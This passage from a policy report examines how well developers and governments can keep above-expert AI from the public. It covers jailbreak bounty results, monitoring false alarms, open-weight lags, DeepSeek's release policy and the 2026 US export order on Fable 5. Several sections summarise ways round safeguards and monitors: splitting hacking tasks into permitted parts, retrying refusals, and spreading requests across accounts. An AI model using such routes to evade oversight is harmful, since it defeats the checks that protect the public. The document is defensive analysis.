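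That system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to use on a large service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper successor that judges each answer together with the request that produced it. The successor ran in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. A probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

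To test the filters, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from an unprotected model. A jailbreak was high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions, and is listed in the table as universal if it worked on all eight.

| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
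|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later version of the 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one in the second row took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours.

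This is good evidence that beating the filters takes skill and time, but weaker evidence that the final system is much better than the earlier ones. At the older design's rate, testers would find between three and four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. A zero in the table also doesn't mean that no universal jailbreak existed. Expert testers outside the reward programme found some for the first two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

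A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two methods on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Since the loss varied so much, they warn that attackers can probably develop methods that reduce accuracy less. An above-expert system could also lose much of its ability and still have more expertise than the person attacking it.

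Jailbreaks are also getting harder for government testers to find. The UK's AI Security Institute took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier tests and several hours in later ones, an increase of roughly 40 times, according to UKTN (2025). Every system it tested still had some weakness. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours to find on one model. A skilled team could do that in less than a working day, so the delay matters mainly if the developer notices the attempts and closes the account before they succeed.

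Davies attributes the improvement to targeted investment by companies, such as adding classifiers, and not to models becoming more capable. Protection varies widely by subject and company. If he is right, an above-expert system won't be safer just because it is more intelligent, and it will be easiest to misuse where its developer has spent little on protection.

Developers who concentrate on one kind of attack can quickly make it less successful. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is valuable for training a rival model. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI ran this test itself, and outsiders may find attacks it didn't include.

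Evidence from the newest models is mixed. Before releasing Fable 5 in June, Anthropic ran a reward programme in which outsiders found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief first test, and later in June the US government ordered that access be suspended because of a claimed jailbreak. Anthropic expects never to be able to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

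For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired several outside companies to attack the hacking safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable alone. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got useful information from two of 200 queries, both on subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses. These results are encouraging, but the tests were short. Trajectory Labs spent less time than the 100 hours it took to find the universal jailbreak in the second row of the table.

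Anthropic judges how serious a jailbreak is by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. These distinctions matter because a method that takes an expert weeks to find is much less dangerous than one anybody can copy from a website. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1.

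Safeguards can get worse from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It was also better at hacking. Given recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, it ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by making the model refuse more high-risk requests, which Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, considers a partial fix. The company acknowledged that the new model is less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work.

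### False alarms

Even accurate monitoring flags far more innocent users than malicious ones if very few users mean harm. Suppose, as an illustration, that a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, that one in a million is malicious, and that monitoring detects 95% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would catch 1,140 of the 1,200 malicious users and miss 60. It would also flag about 1.2 million innocent people, so only about one in 1,050 flagged users would be malicious.

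People couldn't review all these cases properly. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 200,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 5,000 reviewers. Each reviewer would come across a malicious user about once a month, and might well miss that user after weeks of clearing innocent ones. Many of the reviewers would also need to understand biology or computer security.

A second filter would make the work manageable for about 55 full-time reviewers. If it flagged 95% of the malicious users passed on by the first filter and cleared 99% of the innocent ones, reviewers would see about 13,000 users, of whom 1,083, or one in twelve, would be malicious. But the two filters together would miss 117 malicious users, compared with 60 for the first filter alone. The calculation assumes that the filters make unrelated mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier overlapped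 less in their judgements than two classifiers did, which helps explain why combining them worked well.

False alarms are so common that developers have to let software make most blocking decisions and save human reviewers for the most serious cases. This is tolerable when a mistake does the user little harm. A student whose chemistry question goes to Opus 4.8 by mistake still gets a good answer. Closing an account or calling the police requires much stronger evidence, so a person usually has to review the case.

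The errors also fall mostly on people whose normal work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security staff. They meet refusals constantly, while most customers rarely will. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi), Mowshowitz wrote that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the weaker model. Axios reported that the leading companies' models were refusing many defenders at high rates. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

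Complaints from such customers give developers a reason to loosen their filters. Anthropic loosened its own less than three months after launching Fable 5, letting Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. Its argument was reasonable, since defenders usually have their software's source code and attackers often have only the compiled program. The company still blocks more than it would like, and says it is keeping a wider safety margin because the model has become better at hacking.

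### When the system knows more than its reviewers

Developers train filters on examples of dangerous content, so someone must first be able to recognize it. That is possible for known weapons. But a general system above expert level might suggest a method that no specialist has seen, and a reviewer could approve the answer without understanding what it makes possible.

Automated reviewers may have the same difficulty. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the second-stage classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Sonnet 4.5 it protected. A smaller model can recognise a question about anthrax but may not recognise that an unfamiliar protein design is harmful. Nobody can yet measure how often a reviewer would miss such harm in the output of an above-expert system.

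Developers can respond by blocking a whole subject, so that the filter only has to recognise the topic. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. Blocking the whole subject is probably the most reliable option for biology, although it denies the best model to researchers who haven't been approved. It would work less well for programming, engineering or persuasion, where harmful requests are mixed in with ordinary work and a block would remove much of what customers pay for.

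Probes may also help because they use the strong model's internal activity. If that model represents an answer as dangerous, a probe might detect this even when a smaller model or a human reviewer would not. Cunningham and colleagues found that their best probe performed almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. But they trained and tested it on harms that people already understood, so its performance on new ones is unknown. A model's written reasoning may also become less useful to reviewers as it gets harder to monitor, a trend that OpenAI says it takes seriously.

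Attackers can also divide harmful work into parts that look harmless. In ten of Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1, testers broke a hacking task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without telling the model the overall goal. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. The other six produced none.

Anthropic replies that these successes took a lot of manual work, applied only to the task tested and depended on the weaker model for the most important steps. It expects less capable models could have produced similar results without Fable. This is plausible because the flaws in the test were already public and well documented. The reply would be less convincing for an above-expert system. That system's answers to the harmless-looking parts of a task could supply the expertise the attacker lacks, and another AI could do the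 manual work. The weaker model would also have improved by then, and could be an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

A company that stores and compares conversations can detect some of these attacks, at least when they come from one account. An attacker who spreads the work over several accounts is harder to detect, and one who uses several companies leaves each with only part of the evidence. Companies could share what they find, but they would have to do it quickly and without exposing the private conversations of millions of innocent customers.

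Checking every customer's identity would make it harder for one person to hold several accounts, but it wouldn't reveal what a customer with no criminal record intends to do. A developer could also approve each person and purpose individually, as OpenAI does for Daybreak, but then the service would no longer be open to the public.

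## How similar systems reach the public from other sources

A developer that vets every customer controls access only to its own system. The public could still get an equivalent if another company published one for download, a competitor independently built and sold one, someone trained an imitation on the original's answers, or a thief released the original's weights. Publishing a system for download is the hardest of these to reverse, and several organisations have measured how far downloadable systems lag behind the most capable ones.

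### How far open models trail closed ones

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026. Both figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

To calculate the 2026 figure, Epoch identified the open model with the highest score so far on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It then found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that open model. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day, and these lags average four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

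That rule is generous, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That was still below the 153.5 scored by Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier.

Özcan and colleagues cite an earlier Epoch report, from 2024, that found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The later three-month average covers some of the same period, so much of the difference probably comes from how Epoch measured the lag.

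The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured only hacking ability, using the institute's own tests. It found that recent open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were suitable for a data analyst with little security training, and the hardest usually needed more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The institute treats the simulations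 as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

Open models were also cheaper. A long run of the simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, Z.ai published the weights of a stronger model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the model can build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview can. If the two models are comparable, an equivalent of Mythos Preview was available to download within five months of Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic had expected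 other companies to need 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Epoch's measurements are less dramatic. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counted from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can probably do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well.

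Open models are capable enough to worry about. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Criminals don't need the newest open model. CrowdStrike, a security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

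### Why the real gap may be longer

Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month figure may be too low. First, open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-model developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Second, a model trained on one kind of question may be much weaker on unfamiliar work.

The index also leaves out models without enough public test results, and leading companies don't always release their best models. If a company uses a system internally for six months before selling it, and an open model matches it four months after that, the open model is ten months behind the original system.

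Open models also look further behind closed ones when measured by ability than by time. In 2026, closed models led by an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model on sale by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

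A model may also score well on tests long before it is useful at work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the open model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. They say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but an open model that matched an above-expert general system on tests might still take longer to match it at work.

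AISI probably made a smaller error in the other direction, slightly underestimating the open models it tested because it did little to get the best performance out of them.

Even a much longer lag would not cover most of a decade. If open models took 18 months to match an above-expert general system built at the start of 2028, people could download an equivalent by the middle of 2029. They might need to rent powerful computers to run it at first. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, although it may take longer for models that small to match an above-expert system.

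These estimates assume that somebody keeps publishing models close to the frontier. Most of the leading open models come from China, where several developers became more cautious in late 2026.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*. It sets out when the company may refuse to publish a model's weights. In July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models.

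The policy also changes how much DeepSeek discloses about safety. A year earlier, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for releasing its V3.2 model without publishing any safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some, since the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had reported in 2025 that it tested for frontier risks internally.

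DeepSeek will now assess each model for four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. It will assign one of three levels, which Inc. Russia describes in the most detail.

| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open models | The standard checks |
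| L2 | As good as the best open models or better, but behind the best closed ones | A further risk assessment and approval by its ethics committee, with staged release as an option |
| L3 | As good as the leading closed models or better, in at least one area | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't show a safety margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit particular abilities. The margin is the gap between the risk that remains after safeguards and the level the company considers unacceptable, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

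Before releasing a model for download, DeepSeek plans to test it without the online service's protections. This is sensible because someone who runs a downloaded copy doesn't have to use them. DeepSeek will also judge each risk area separately, so a model that trails the leaders overall could still be rated L3 for hacking.

DeepSeek makes the decision itself. Its ethics committee will have at least seven members and may include outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, and the company will review the policy at least once a year. But it documents the safety margin internally. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is only beginning. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether DeepSeek applied the policy strictly.

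Even if DeepSeek follows the policy, the public could still use a general system above human-expert level. The company decides separately whether to offer a model through its website or to paying software developers, so it could withhold an L3 model's weights and still let anyone use the model online.

The levels also depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek builds an above-expert general system in 2030 that equals the best closed ones, and keeps the weights private because the system is L3. If the closed models have moved ahead a year later, the same system is only L2, and the ethics committee could approve it for download. Once another company publishes a stronger open model, DeepSeek's system falls to L1. The system would be just as dangerous, but DeepSeek's rules would be easier to satisfy. A fixed limit on ability would avoid this problem, but DeepSeek would have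 to withhold a dangerous model even after its competitors had published equivalents.

DeepSeek has not closed any particular model under the policy.

### What other Chinese developers hold back

Alibaba went further in November, when it released the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They report this alongside other companies' efforts to reduce their models' hacking abilities after the Chinese government proposed restricting exports of such technology. But Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, because customers can then use it only through services that Alibaba controls.

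Other companies kept publishing weights but tried to make the models less useful to attackers. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, Tencent removed material on developing cyberattacks, reverse-engineering software and breaking into networks from the training data for Hy4, which it released on 4 November. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

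These changes are recent, and the industry has published little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them.

If DeepSeek and Alibaba both kept their best weights private, the open-weight lag would probably grow. But one capable company that still published its weights could keep the lag short, and it would attract customers who want to run models on their own machines. Inc. Russia names Moonshot as one alternative for these customers if DeepSeek closes its strongest models.

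### Whether safeguards can survive a download

Refusal training is the only one of a public service's safeguards that stays in a downloaded model, and people with the weights can often remove it. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also weaken it by accident when they train the model further.

Attackers can often get past a model's safeguards without altering the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their usual safeguards.

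A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used automated filters to remove text about biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models knew much less about biological threats than unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated subjects.

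The researchers then tried to train the dangerous material back into the models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards in open-weight models had withstood. The main weakness was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the request or the model found it with a search tool.

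That weakness would matter more in a general system above expert level. A small model may have no information about a pathogen and be unable to interpret much of the papers someone gives it. A system that reads and reasons better than nearly any biologist could get the information from the same papers, or work out some of the missing steps from ordinary biology. Filtering might still stop people who don't know what to look for.

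Filtering out dangerous data probably works worse for hacking than for biology, because finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing and repairing them, which customers want models to do. Moonshot removed dangerous hacking data, but Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that its model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important benchmark. The model might have scored higher without the filtering, so this result does not prove that the filtering was useless. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called filtering "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but said that no method eliminates the risk.

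Some people think the benefits of open-weight AI justify its weak safeguards. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks Delangue's claim is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its methods within a week as a ransomware gang can.

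Better filtering could make publishing a system safer, but it would block some uses without excluding the public. It could even speed up public access, because a developer such as DeepSeek could use filtering to show the safety margin its policy requires.

### Building an equivalent from scratch

Even if every developer stopped publishing weights, other companies could build equivalent systems and sell access to them. Building them would cost less as training methods improved, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect.

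Suppose, for illustration, that the training run for the first general AI system above human-expert level costs $1 billion. If better methods cut the computing needed to match it threefold a year, a matching run five years later would cost about $4.1 million ($1 billion divided by 3⁵, or 243). At sixfold a year, it would cost about $130,000 ($1 billion divided by 6⁵, or 7,776).

| Years after the first system | Cost if efficiency improves 3 times a year | Cost if it improves 6 times a year |
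|---|---|---|
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million |
| 5 | $4.1 million | $130,000 |

The calculation assumes that the rate and the price of computing stay constant, and that followers learn or rediscover the better methods. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further, while secrecy would slow the decline. The figures cover only the final training run, and a follower must also pay for staff, data and failed experiments. If the whole project cost ten times as much as that run, matching the system after five years would cost about $41 million at the slower rate, which many companies could still afford.

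Nobody knows how fast the computation needed to train a model of a given ability is falling, and different comparisons give very different rates. According to Epoch's data, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 21 trillion trillion calculations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher with 3.3 trillion trillion, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 33 trillion trillion. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 scored higher ten months later with an estimated 4.4 trillion trillion, a reduction of more than sevenfold in less than a year.

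Comparing single pairs of models isn't enough to establish the rate. Some of the computing figures are estimates, and newer models may do better on public tests than in everyday use. They may also have been trained on stronger models' answers, in which case part of the saving depended on someone else's expensive training run.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for caution in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found that most of the efficiency gains they could account for came from innovations that help more as models get larger, so a developer with a small budget would benefit less than the average rate suggests. If this also holds for future methods, the $130,000 figure is the least reliable in the table.

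The first two or three years matter more for public access than the fifth. A system reaches the public once one company with perhaps $100 million to spend can match it and chooses to sell its version. If efficiency triples each year, the cost of matching a $1 billion system falls to $100 million in a little over two years. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the cost would fall to $125 million after three years.

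If the first system appeared at the start of 2028, the exclusion would therefore fail before the end of 2036 at any of these rates, unless every capable company held back. If it appeared at the start of 2035, followers would still need over $100 million at the end of 2036 at the slower rate, and time to train and test their own system.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation makes it cheaper for a developer to catch up, because its model can learn from a stronger model's answers how to solve problems instead of working them out by trial and error.

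Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude's outputs to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that February in a memo to a US House committee. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders can't easily check who controlled the accounts.

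If Anthropic's figures are right, each account sent about 670 requests on average. An ordinary programmer could send that many, so a limit on each account low enough to stop the practice would also annoy genuine customers. The developer instead has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending similar requests.

Developers can also make each answer less useful for training by hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does with GPT-6.2 Astra. But customers must still see the final answers, and a follower can train on those.

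Outsiders can't distill a system that its developer uses only internally, because they never see its answers. Withholding the strongest systems would therefore probably lengthen the open-weight lag. Researchers measured the current lag while the leading companies were selling most of their strong models, so it may be a poor guide to a period when they sold none.

The effect is limited because followers could keep training on the weaker models already on sale and discover the remaining methods themselves. If the developer sold specialised products built on the hidden system, as some Anthropic and OpenAI employees propose, competitors could also learn from those. A product for chemists would reveal less than a general assistant, but several such products together might reveal a lot.

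### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to pay for training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to attack weights and sets out five levels of security. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 2 against professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 against criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 protects against most operations by the countries best at hacking, and level 5 against the operations those countries consider most important.

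For public access, level 3 may matter more than level 5, although level 5 matters most for an international race. A government that stole a general system above expert level would have good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing it would also give it to the government's enemies. A criminal gang might sell access, and a single employee who believed that everyone should have the system might put it online, which could end a restriction that had held for years.

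Model weights have often leaked through people who had permission to hold them, as with Meta's first LLaMA model. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Developers can avoid such leaks by giving approved users access to a model only through the developer's own servers.

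Intruders can gain remote access to a model too, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. But a developer that discovers this can cut them off, leaving them with only the answers they have already received.

Security also has to hold for the whole period, at every company with an equivalent system. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance each year of a theft or leak that makes its weights public. Over nine years, the chance of at least one such incident is about 17% with one developer and 60% with five. Real risks would change over time, and the systems might help both attackers and security staff.

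If the system's weights were stolen and leaked, large cloud companies would probably refuse to host them, so ordinary people would have to find an illegal service or enough hardware of their own before they could use the system.

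## What governments have done and can do to restrict release

Unlike a single developer, a government can give orders to every company in its territory. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its best models, and everyone lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

### A voluntary review, then an order

The episode began on 2 June, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the review covered. The developer of a covered model could give the government access for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access, and would work with officials to choose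 those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

The order gives the government no power to keep a model from the public. Developers can decline to take part in the review, which cannot be used as authority for compulsory licensing. The order requires no waiting period between release to trusted partners and release to everyone else. Because the review covers only hacking ability, it could also miss a system that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless considers the order significant because it sets up a process for testing models before release.

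Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The government had helped test it and approved the release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The department gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Within hours, the company shut down both models for all customers.

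### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter covered "deemed exports" as well as ordinary ones. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to a German student in Boston, as well as to a customer in Berlin. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

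Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address shows where a customer lives, but not their citizenship.

Checking passports at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many requests reach a model through other companies' software, including internal tools and autonomous agents. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each employee whose work led to a request. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such controls might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

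The American public lost access only because screening users by nationality was impractical. Export controls on foreign nationals don't stop US citizens or permanent residents from using a model in the United States. If developers build reliable nationality checks, a similar order could exclude foreigners and still leave hundreds of millions of people in the country with access.

### The jailbreak claim

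The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Rozenshtein cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, for the government's side. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and acted only when it refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

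Anthropic called it a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over weaknesses this minor would stop practically all new releases across the industry.

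Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had sales at stake, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said practically nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Officials may still have had reason to act before they knew how serious the jailbreak was. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking help, the cautious choice is to stop access first and examine the technical claims afterwards. That is a good argument for a suspension of a few days, but it becomes less convincing once testers have had time to check whether models already on sale can give the same help.

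The government's political dispute with Anthropic makes its motives harder to judge. Anthropic was already in court over the Department of War's demand to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

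### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. His letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, listed the organisations in an annex. Anthropic restored the model to US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 came back before the version built for the public, which has more safeguards. For a few days, the government decided which organisations could use Anthropic's best model.

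Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

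Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order stating that it did not make government approval mandatory.

### Whether the order was lawful

The government's weakest legal point is its claim that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill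 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

The Commerce Department could reply that distillation lets foreign developers acquire a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

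The government also restricted foreigners of every nationality under a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic, and suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped people build tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without specifying any kind of answer.

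An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little reason to settle these questions quickly. A developer could challenge a future order but would probably obey it during the case, as Anthropic did. Even a legally doubtful order can therefore keep a model from the public for weeks, though keeping it away for years would require an order that survives in court.

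### GPT-5.6 Sol

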